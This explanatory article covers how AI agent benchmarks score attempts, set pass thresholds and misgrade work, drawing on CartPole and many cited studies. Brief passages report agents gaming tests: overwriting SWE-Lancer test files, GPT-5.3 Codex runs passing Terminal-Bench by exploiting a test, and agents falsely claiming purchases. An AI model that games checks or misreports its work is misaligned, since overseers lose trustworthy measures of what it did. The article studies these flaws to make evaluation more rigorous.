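# Task scores and success criteria in AI agent benchmarks

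## Attempts, scores and success criteria

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions and responding to the results. Most current agents consist of a language model plus software that lets it run commands, call other programs or exchange messages with a user. An agent benchmark is a set of problems on which developers and outside evaluators test agents, with rules for marking the results. People use benchmark results to support claims such as "this agent can handle refund requests". Any such claim depends on one rule that gives a single attempt at a single problem a numerical score, and a separate rule that turns a series of those scores into a yes or a no.

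### The two functions

A *task instance* is one concrete problem, with its starting state, tools and limits. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes as an example. Finding a way through a maze is a task, and one particular maze, with its size, walls and goal fixed, is an instance of it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a case more typical of current agents. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, contains 507 simulated business requests. In one kind of request, an employee of an online bank wants access to an internal application. The task instance consists of the company's records before the request, the employee's goal, the agent's tools, a program that plays the employee, and hidden checks on the records afterwards.

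An *attempt* is one run of the agent on one task instance, from a fresh start. Li and colleagues reset the records before each attempt and give it its own isolated session. Otherwise, if one attempt granted the access, the next would start from a different problem.

A *score function*, s, gives each attempt a number:

s(attempt) = a number

An attempt's score is often a number from 0 to 1. On Thinkingbox-Bench, the score is 1 if the attempt satisfies every check and 0 otherwise. The definition in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) also allows intermediate scores for partly correct answers.

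A *success criterion*, C, takes a series of n scores and returns a verdict:

C(s₁, s₂, ..., sₙ) = true or false

C takes only scores as input, so a fact about the attempts that the score function leaves out, such as a rude message to the employee, cannot affect the verdict. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) also separates scoring from the verdict in its proposed scale of AI autonomy. Each task instance has a score between 0 and 1, and separate thresholds, called level gates, determine whether an agent has reached a level.

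In everyday usage, "success" can mean that one attempt went well or that the agent was judged favourably overall. It helps to use "pass" only for a single attempt, which passes when its score reaches a *pass threshold*, and "success criterion" for the standard that an agent meets or fails to meet.

### CartPole as a full example

CartPole is a small control problem from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. It needs no language model, and each of its two functions fits on one line. OpenAI included it in OpenAI Gym, a 2016 toolkit of test problems. A pole is attached by a free joint to the top of a cart, which slides along a track. At every step, the agent pushes the cart left or right.

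Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation page in the toolkit's successor, gives the details. Each attempt starts with the cart and pole almost at rest, at small random offsets. The attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or, in version 0, after 200 steps. The agent earns one point per step, so the score is simply how long the pole stayed up:

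s(attempt) = number of steps before the attempt ends, at most 200

The Gym wiki states the criterion for version 0, under which the problem counts as solved at an average of at least 195 over 100 consecutive attempts:

C(s₁, ..., s₁₀₀) = true if (s₁ + ... + s₁₀₀) / 100 ≥ 195

A perfect series of 100 attempts totals 20,000 steps and the criterion requires 19,500, so an agent can lose up to 500 steps and still solve CartPole. An agent that drops the pole after 10 steps in two attempts and lasts the full 200 in the other 98 loses 380 steps, so it has solved CartPole. A third such fall would lower its average to 194.3, and it would fail. An agent that drops the pole at step 195 in every attempt has also solved CartPole, even though it never keeps the pole up to the end.

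Gymnasium also offers a different score function for the same problem, with the same physics and pushes. It gives 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the attempt fails, and the threshold is 0. If an evaluator applies that threshold to the average of 100 attempts, a single fall puts the average below it, so both of the agents just described fail.

The CartPole threshold of 195 has no deep justification. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) wrote in *OpenAI Gym* that they chose the threshold for each problem "in an ad-hoc way", and gave as an example 90% of the best performance that a very heavily trained agent can achieve. A well-trained CartPole agent reaches the ceiling of 200, so that example would give a threshold of 180. The choice was loose partly because they wanted to measure how fast an algorithm learns, by counting the attempts it needs before its average performance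 exceeds the threshold. An arbitrary threshold does limited harm there because every algorithm faces the same one, but it is a weaker basis for saying that an agent can balance a pole.

Version 1 of the problem raised the limit to 500 steps and the threshold to 475. An attempt could now last two and a half times as long, and the threshold fell from 97.5% to 95% of the maximum score. Brockman and colleagues had promised a new version number for any such change, because results from before and after it are not comparable. Small details of the task also affect whether results are comparable. A looser limit on the pole's lean would make the task easier, for example, but even for this toy problem the sources disagree on what the limit is. It is 12 degrees in Gymnasium, 15 on the OpenAI Gym wiki's *Leaderboard*, and 20.9 on the same wiki's CartPole page, perhaps a slip for 0.209 radians, which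 is 12 degrees.

The leaderboard also shows that a task can have a score function but no success criterion. For Pendulum-v0, another control problem, users posted averages over 100 attempts ranging from about −107 to −152. The leaderboard lists the problem as "unsolved", which it defines as having no threshold, so no score could count as solving it.

The word "consecutive" in the CartPole rule calls for caution because a learning agent's scores change as it trains. A developer who watches the running average until it crosses 195 is more likely to wrongly conclude that the agent has solved the task than one who fixes the 100 attempts in advance.

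### Four verdicts on ten scores

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at CartPole version 0 and scores

41, 200, 200, 198, 200, 200, 63, 200, 120, 200.

In this example, an attempt passes if it lasts at least 195 steps. An evaluator might reasonably apply any of the following four criteria to these invented scores.

| Criterion | What the scores give | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 195 | Average of 162.2 | No |
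| At least one pass | Seven passes | Yes |
| All ten attempts pass | Three failures | No |
| Five passes in a row | Attempts 2 to 6 | Yes |

Only the last of the four criteria depends on the order of the scores. If the first and fourth scores change places, the longest run of passes shrinks to three and the agent no longer meets the criterion, even though its ten scores are the same.

Some of the criteria imply others. If all ten attempts pass, the other three criteria are also met. An average of 195 guarantees at least one pass, since ten scores below 195 cannot average 195. But neither the average nor the run of five implies the other. The table shows a run of five with an average below 195, and an agent that alternates between 200 and 194 steps averages 197 without ever passing twice in a row.

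The right success criterion depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep one that works may need only one pass. A company whose agent handles refund requests gets one attempt per customer, so it has reason to care whether every attempt passes. In benchmark reports, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k pass.

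On real data, the gap between passing a task at least once and passing it every time can be very large. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 business tasks 20 times per model. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, passed 51.70% of its attempts. It passed at least once on 89.35% of the tasks and all 20 times on 10.93%. Either of the last two figures, reported alone, would be accurate but would badly mislead readers about the agent.

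Some evaluators combine criteria into a graded verdict. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) gives each experiment a ratio and counts 1 or more as a pass. The verdict is green if at least 95% of experiments pass, yellow if the average ratio is at least 1 but fewer than 95% pass, and red if the average is below 1. Yellow is useful because it identifies agents that do well on average but fail too often to rely on. The definitions of green and red can overlap. If 96% of experiments have a ratio of exactly 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.96, so the result meets both definitions.

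### What "the agent" includes

All these verdicts apply to an agent, which includes both a model and the software around it. This software, called the *harness* or scaffold, prepares the model's inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

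Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, measured how much the choice of harness can affect scores. They ran every combination of four models and four harnesses on the same tasks, four times each. On a set of 45 software repair problems, the model Kimi K2.7 passed 10.56% of attempts in the harness Codex CLI and 48.89% in OpenCode. The harness also changed how models ranked. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.11% to 30.56% in Codex CLI, but MiniMax M3 won by 62.78% to 32.22% in OpenCode. A claim that one of these models is better at repairing software is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness.

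The effect is sometimes smaller. On VitaBench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, switching among the same four harnesses changed Kimi K2.7's score by only about four percentage points. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports a spread of 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness, compared with 4.9 to 7.2 points across harnesses when the model stayed fixed. The model mattered more there, but a five-point difference can still determine whether an agent meets a threshold.

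"The agent" in a verdict has to mean a fixed combination of model, harness, tools and budget, because scores depend on the budget too. Chojecki defines a score only relative to a limit on resources, such as computation time, the number of calls or the amount of human help. Brockman and colleagues had already noted that arbitrary amounts of computation can boost final performance, which turns a comparison of algorithms into a comparison of computing resources. If a developer doubles the time limit after a failed test and tries again, the new scores belong to a different agent and can't be added to the old series.

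### What it did, how often, and on which tasks

In the invented example, the agent passed seven out of ten attempts, and the four verdicts in the table describe only those ten attempts. Most readers of a benchmark want to know how often the agent would pass if testing continued.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats each attempt as a toss of a weighted coin. For a fixed agent, task instance and grader (the program, model or person that applies the score function), each attempt has a definite probability of passing, called the *success rate*. Evaluators can't observe this rate directly, so they estimate it by the share of attempts that passed. Seven passes in ten attempts give an estimate of 0.7, but an agent with a success rate of 0.5 would also pass at least seven of ten attempts about 17% of the time, if its attempts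 are independent.

A success rate on one task instance doesn't show how the agent would do on others. Burden imagines a version of the chess computer Deep Blue that beats a world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether such a system is good at chess. An average over many games would partly answer this, but it would depend on the opponents. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 on two tasks. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent's overall rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the proportions are reversed, it is 0.65. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* concludes that two tasks that differ only in how often each kind of input occurs are formally different tasks.

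In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US standards agency NIST names two quantities that a benchmark average might estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from the choice of questions. More attempts at the same tasks can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as desired but, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, cannot correct for an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

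To keep these sources of uncertainty apart, Milletarì and Kundu arrange test data in a hierarchy with three levels:

- A *scenario* is a setting with its own set of tools and its own initial state, such as a retailer's order system.
- An *instance* is one specific task within a scenario, such as one customer's refund.
- A *sample* is one attempt at one instance.

Evaluators can estimate how often an agent passes an instance by sampling it repeatedly. How far the result applies to other work depends partly on the differences between instances and between scenarios. Thinkingbox-Bench has five scenarios with about 100 instances each, and each model attempts every instance 20 times, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model.

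Terms differ between sources, which can confuse readers who compare them. Inspect's *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, uses "sample" for what Milletarì and Kundu call an instance.

| Term | Milletarì and Kundu | Anthropic | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instance | instance | task | sample |
| Attempt | sample | trial | epoch |
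| Grader | grader | grader | scorer |

Inspect's design follows the same levels. A scorer marks each attempt, a "reducer" combines the repeated attempts at one instance into a single score, and a "metric" summarises the scores across instances. The default reducer takes the mean, but a user can replace it with the maximum, or with a rule that gives 1 if at least two attempts pass. This can change the final figure even though the agent's attempts are the same.

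A success criterion can apply at any level of the hierarchy, and the result may differ between levels. For example, a criterion might require an agent to pass at least 60% of its attempts. According to Milletarì and Kundu's figures, Qwen3.8-27B before extra training passed 64.0% in retail, 53.4% in hotel booking, 47.9% in both car insurance and bank support, and 45.7% in consulting services. It meets the requirement only in retail and fails on the benchmark as a whole. Even the retail result is certain only for the 98 retail tasks in the test. As an estimate for retail tasks in general, the 64.0% has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 4.1 points, slightly more than the 4.0 points by which it exceeds the requirement.

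## How a single attempt is scored

The 4.1-point standard error on those retail tasks accounts only for chance and is calculated as if the grader marked every attempt correctly. Graders do make mistakes, which depend on what they read and compute. Most agent benchmarks use one or more of five kinds of score function: tests on code, comparison of the final state with an expected state, weighted checks, measured quantities, and rubrics that a language model applies.

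### Tests on code

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, was long the standard example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set, which already passes on the old code, checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

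Tests show only how code behaves on the inputs they try, so a wrong patch can pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The developer's original fix converted the password to text first. Agents wrote 25 patches that skipped this conversion, and all of them passed because the test tried only a password that was already text.

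Tests can also fail a correct patch. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a patch that fixes the bug but names the function differently fails immediately. OpenAI calls such tests narrow. Wide tests check behavior that the description leaves out. A problem from SymPy, an algebra library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

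These faults all arise because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, whereas a benchmark needs tests that accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one.

### The final state

An agent's work often creates or changes records in a system, such as a booking, a refund or an edited file. After the attempt, the grader compares those records with what a successful attempt should have left. It doesn't have to rely on the agent's closing message, which may report a purchase that the agent never made.

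*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 24 simulated tasks from daily life, business and software. Each task has a *goal predicate*, G, a yes-or-no condition on the final state or the submitted answer. In one trip-booking task, the final state must contain exactly one valid outbound ticket, one valid return ticket and one suitable hotel stay, all within budget. Any combination that meets the condition counts, so an agent can book a different train from the one in the reference solution and still succeed.

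Two more conditions cover how the agent got there. P requires that the agent broke none of the task's rules along the way, for example by holding two tickets for the same leg. E requires that the records the agent saw support what it reports. Where all three apply, the joint score is

J = G × P × E

Suppose an agent's repair to a program passes every test, but the agent never ran the tests on the code it submitted. Then G and P are 1 and E is 0, so J is 0. An evaluator who only wants a working program would use G, while one who wants to trust the agent's reports would use J. Zhu, Wang and colleagues treat G as the main result and report the other scores beside it.

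Twelve of the tasks also have a version in which the first request to make a change, such as issuing a refund, gets an unclear reply like "pending". An agent may then leave the refund unpaid by assuming the request worked, or pay it twice by repeating the request. The grader detects both mistakes by checking the refunds in the records. Across fifteen models, agents completed the task in 67 of 180 attempts when the first request had worked, and in 14 of 180 when it had not.

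State comparison misgrades attempts when the expected state is too specific or too easy to reach. If several final states would satisfy the user but the grader accepts only one, attempts that reach the others fail. If the expected state is the same as the starting state, an agent that does nothing passes.

### Weighted checks and checkpoints

For longer tasks, evaluators often split the work into yes-or-no checks and give partial credit. Let bᵢ be 1 if the attempt passes check i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the weight of that check. The score for m checks is

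s = (w₁b₁ + ... + wₘbₘ) / (w₁ + ... + wₘ)

*VibeLifeBench* (2026) uses this formula for personal-assistant tasks that span several simulated weeks and have a median of 58 checks each. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) weights all checks equally in its partial score, but an attempt that fails one check also fails every check that depends on it.

Take an invented task. A company's sales report takes 60 seconds to run, and the agent has to speed it up without changing the figures. An expert has already got it down to 12 seconds. The grader makes four checks, worth 10 points in total:

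- The agent identifies the slow database query (1 point).
- The report shows the same figures as before (4 points).
- The report runs in 20 seconds or less (3 points).
- The manager receives a message with the new running time (2 points).

In attempt A, the agent finds the query, keeps the figures correct, sends the message and cuts the time to 24 seconds. It fails only the speed check, so it scores 7/10 = 0.7.

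Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, add a bonus for finishing. Their benchmark simulates a small software company, and each task has checkpoints that carry points. The score is

s = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the attempt passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Attempt A now scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0 = 0.35. With this formula an incomplete attempt always stays below 0.5, and if attempt A had brought the report down to 19 seconds it would have scored 1.

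The bonus noticeably changes scores in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Xu and colleagues tested, fully completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged 39.3% under the formula with the bonus. These figures imply that, on the same attempts, it earned an average of about 48.3% of the points per task.

The choice of weights matters just as much. In attempt B, the agent gets the report down to 8 seconds, but the figures are wrong. Nobody can use the report, yet the attempt earns 6 of the 10 points, nearly as many as attempt A. *VibeLifeBench* guards against this by giving its largest weights to safety checks, so leaking personal information loses far more points than a cosmetic slip. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, also allows negative weights for bad features and divides by the sum of the positive weights only. With an extra item worth −6 for changing the figures,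 attempt B would score (6 − 6)/10 = 0.

### Measured quantities

Some tasks have no natural end. A program could always run a little faster, and a simulated shop could always make more profit. The grader measures the quantity, r, and places it on a scale between a baseline, b, and a reference, c:

s = (r − b) / (c − b), with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1

The baseline gets 0 and the reference gets 1. The formula also works when lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then both negative. Attempt A scores (24 − 60)/(12 − 60) = 0.75. Attempt B beats the expert's time and scores 1 despite its wrong figures, so the scale needs a separate validity condition. *EngiWorld* (2026), which uses this scale for some of its engineering design tasks, gives 0 to any design that breaks a hard constraint.

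The table adds attempt C, which passes every check and runs in 18 seconds.

| Attempt | Weighted checks | Checkpoints with bonus | Scaled running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 24 seconds, figures correct | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| B: 8 seconds, figures wrong | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00, or 0 with a validity condition |
| C: 18 seconds, figures correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Attempt C is six seconds faster than attempt A, so it scores 0.30 higher under weighted checks, 0.65 higher with the bonus and 0.13 higher on the scale of running times.

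What a score of 1 means depends on the reference. *OWE-Bench* (2026) has 26 engineering tasks on this scale. On six of them, the reference is an exact answer, such as solving every chess puzzle. On six others it is an estimated engineering limit, and on two it is a target that the task's authors chose. An average of 60% across such tasks therefore doesn't mean 60% of human ability. Because the lower limit is 0, an agent that makes things much worse gets the same score as one that changes nothing. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which asks agents to tune the settings of machine learning programs, sets the lower limit at −1.

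A less obvious problem is that the score depends on how the evaluator expresses the quantity. Attempt A scored 0.75 in seconds per report. In reports per minute, the baseline is 1, attempt A reaches 2.5 and the expert reaches 5, so the score is (2.5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.375. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, recommend logarithms for positive quantities such as running time:

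s = log(r/b) / log(c/b)

Attempt A then scores 0.57 either way. The argument for the logarithmic formula rests on two requirements. The score should depend only on the ratio of the result to the baseline, so that units don't matter, and successive improvements should add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice the credit of doubling it once. The logarithm is the only continuous function that meets both. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contest problems, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total score under the linear formula and 11% under the logarithmic one.

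Either formula becomes unstable when the reference barely beats the baseline, because the denominator is then close to zero. Dong, Zhan and Hu found a code-speed task on which the expert had gained only 0.1%. Without a cap on scores, that one task would have contributed a third of the total for its benchmark of several hundred tasks. They capped scores at 3 instead of 1, which still gives agents credit for beating the expert.

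The target score can also be set incorrectly. Anthropic reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark where agents were instructed to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instructions failed, doing worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

### Rubrics that a model marks

A travel plan or market survey can have many good versions, and there is no test to run on it, so the grader is usually a language model with a *rubric*, a written description of what good work contains. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the criteria in advance, but not the answer, for 77 such tasks on the live web, such as finding a bag for under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking.

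Their grading has three steps. Programs first check whatever they can, such as whether the costs add up. A language model then compares the agent's factual claims with the web pages the agent cites. Finally, a model acting as judge reads the work and these findings and marks each part from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5. The score is a weighted average of the marks, rescaled from 0 to 1. A failed check doesn't automatically lower the score, since a page that won't load may matter little to the plan as a whole.

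The first two steps lower the scores considerably. On the same 50 pieces of work, the average score was 0.50 with all three steps and 0.67 when the judge had only the rubric. With only the rubric, the judge probably gave credit for claims it could not check.

To test the judge, Huang and colleagues had two people mark 72 parts of the agents' work. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.63 between the judge and the people, and 0.64 between the two people. The judge was thus about as good as a second human marker, but the human markers often disagreed. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.93 between its model judges and human experts on 50 tasks. That doesn't prove its judges are better, because kappa also depends on how much the work varies in quality.

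Scores on live websites also go out of date. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same work after 20 days, its average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. The drop is sensible, since outdated advice is less useful to a shopper, but it means that two agents' scores are comparable only if the evaluator grades their work at about the same time.

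### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for trusting a result. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The paper turns these conditions into practical checks, called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applies them to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

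The benchmark tau-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader passes it if the records are unchanged. An agent that returns nothing also changes no records, so it passes all of these tasks. It therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent using GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

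Zhu, Jin and colleagues first describe this as a failure of task validity, because the agent doesn't need to know the ticket rules, and later list it among the failed outcome checks. Both descriptions fit. An evaluator could fix the benchmark by requiring an explicit refusal or by reporting the impossible tasks separately.

Other faults that they found ran in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
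|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Random test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | Share of correct programs about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | For one attack, the grader looks for the command SLEEP in a log, even if the database never ran it | Success rate 32.5 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
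| WebArena (website tasks) | The grader accepts irrelevant extra text and some empty answers | Success rate 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | One agent's success rate on browser tasks 28 points too low |

### Wrong passes

Yu and colleagues built stricter tests to find other patches that, like the Django ones, wrongly pass SWE-bench Verified. They first had a language model write tests for code that the repair affects but the existing tests never run. Then they had a model write plausible but faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

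Dong, Zhan and Hu found that the stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. The range matters because an equal share of wrong passes would lower every score in proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. The differences between agents were larger than chance would explain, and the errors were far larger than the typical gap of 0.2 to 0.4 points between neighbours on the leaderboard.

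The stricter tests may themselves reject some good patches. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting tests that depended on details of the original repair. But the Django issue, as they summarise it, is a request for a new way of passing on the password and doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. A strict reader could therefore call the added test wide, in OpenAI's sense, and the 25 patches correct. The 17.7% figure depends partly on judgement about what each task required.

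### Wrong fails

OpenAI looked for tests that reject correct solutions in the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems reviewed, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for behavior the problem didn't describe. The 138 problems were the ones most likely to be faulty, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, enough to limit the scores of the best agents.

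A pass can be suspicious when the tests require something that the problem description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that the name came from its memory of Django's public release notes.

OpenAI responded by recommending a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That figure includes both tasks whose tests reject correct solutions and tasks whose tests are too lax and accept wrong ones.

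Similar errors occur in scoring agents that operate websites and desktop programs through the screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its result, and in the other 7 the task itself was broken. For example, WebArena failed an agent that had correctly listed the five books the task asked for, and one OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data.

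| Benchmark | Failures re-examined | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, and even the overall figure has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 attempts that two language models and two groups of people all judged, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on who judged them. The audit covered only failures, so it gives no estimate of wrong passes.

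Grading errors can make an agent seem much less capable than it is. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The grader had rejected answers such as 96.12 because it expected 96.124991..., and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after corrections to the grading and a switch to a less restrictive harness, so the increase can't be attributed to grading alone. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now lists the benchmark as solved.

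### Why more attempts do not help

Let q be the share of attempts that the grader passes, u the share of those passes that are wrong, and v the share of fails that are wrong. The share of attempts that really succeeded is

p = q(1 − u) + (1 − q)v

Suppose the grader passes 75% of an agent's attempts. If u = 17.7% and v = 15.3%, the agent actually succeeded in about 66% of them. These two rates come from different benchmarks and serve only as an illustration. With 100 independent attempts, the 75% has a standard error of 4.3 points. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the estimate is still about 9 points too high.

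Repetition averages out a grader's random inconsistency but not its systematic faults. When Huang and colleagues had their judge mark the same work five times, the averages stayed between 85.5% and 86.3%, and a mean of the five would vary even less. But the Pylint test rejects a patch with a different function name every time, and the agent that returns nothing would still pass 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks however many attempts it made. If one pass is enough to count as success, more attempts can make the result less accurate. With a grader that randomly passes 5% of bad attempts, an agent that can't do the task has a 64% chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts.

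To correct for the error, an evaluator has to estimate u and v, which differ between agents, by checking a sample of each agent's passes and fails by hand. The sample size limits the precision of the result. If a reviewer checks 100 passes and finds 18 wrong, the estimate of u has a standard error of 3.8 points. For an agent with a 75% pass rate, this alone adds about 2.9 points of uncertainty to the estimate of p, however many attempts the agent makes.

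## Turning a score into pass or fail

An agent's success rate depends on the threshold, τ, that its score must reach to pass a task. Evaluators usually set τ by requiring every check to pass, using a human result, or choosing a fixed number.

### Where the threshold comes from

The strictest choice is τ = 1, so that an attempt passes only if it meets every check. This suits work that is useless unless complete. For example, a software repair can't go live if it fixes one bug but breaks the login page. The pass rate is also easy to interpret. If the checks are sound, a 60% pass rate means that 60% of the attempts needed no further work. But the standard gets harsher as the number of checks grows, and some failed attempts would take only a minute to correct. The median task in *VibeLifeBench* has 58 checks. An agent that meets each check 99% of the time would meet all 58 only 56% of the time,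 if its mistakes are independent.

A human result can also serve as the threshold. MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle data science competitions, counts an attempt as a pass if it earns a medal, and METR also converts scores to passes. A human threshold gives a pass some meaning outside the benchmark, but that meaning depends on who the humans were, because the median contestant is easier to beat in a weak contest. An agent also gets no extra credit for beating the threshold by a wide margin.

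A fixed number is convenient when the tasks have little in common. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, use 0.75 for 300 tasks that range from handling email to editing video. Their score is

s = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is the weighted share of the task's requirements that the agent met. Robustness measures how well the agent recovers from tool failures that the evaluators cause on purpose, and it equals 1 if there were none. The main test runs had none, so every safe attempt automatically received the full 0.2 for robustness and reached the pass threshold of 0.75 once its completion reached (0.75 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.69. A pass therefore required about 69% of the weighted requirements, rather than 75%.

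The safety factor is a separate rule that sets the whole score to 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action. In one task, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people named Zhang. An agent that writes to one of them without asking which one is meant scores 0, and nine of the 14 models did this on all three attempts. Ye and colleagues argue that an agent that takes one forbidden irreversible action is "not partially deployable". Because the rule treats a minor violation like a severe one, they record the type of each violation so that other evaluators can apply graded penalties without rerunning the agents.

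### What a pass discards

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, includes a task to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the query's running time, compares it with a threshold and then discards the measurement. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that 18 of the 89 tasks work this way. They reran 13 of the 18 with four models, three times each, changing the tests only to print the measured quantity as well.

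On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, pass-or-fail scoring separated GPT-5.3 Codex from the other three models but did not distinguish between Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed on every run. Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, however, while the other two managed 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution. The printed numbers also helped to expose cheating, because the two GPT-5.3 Codex runs that had passed by exploiting the test both had conspicuous values.

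The extra detail helped much less with ranking the models overall. It separated one more pair of models than pass or fail did, and that difference disappeared when the comparison included only passing runs. With three attempts per task, the evidence is good for individual tasks but weak for the models overall. The problem is also less common in other benchmarks. Dong, Zhan and Hu checked samples of 20 to 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and the customer service benchmark τ²-bench, and found no test that compared a measured quantity with a threshold.

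A pass also does not show what the attempt cost. The top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are statistically tied, but among the four with known prices, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. Dong, Zhan and Hu recommend reporting cost beside the score, because a figure that combined the two on ALE-Bench mostly ranked models by cost.

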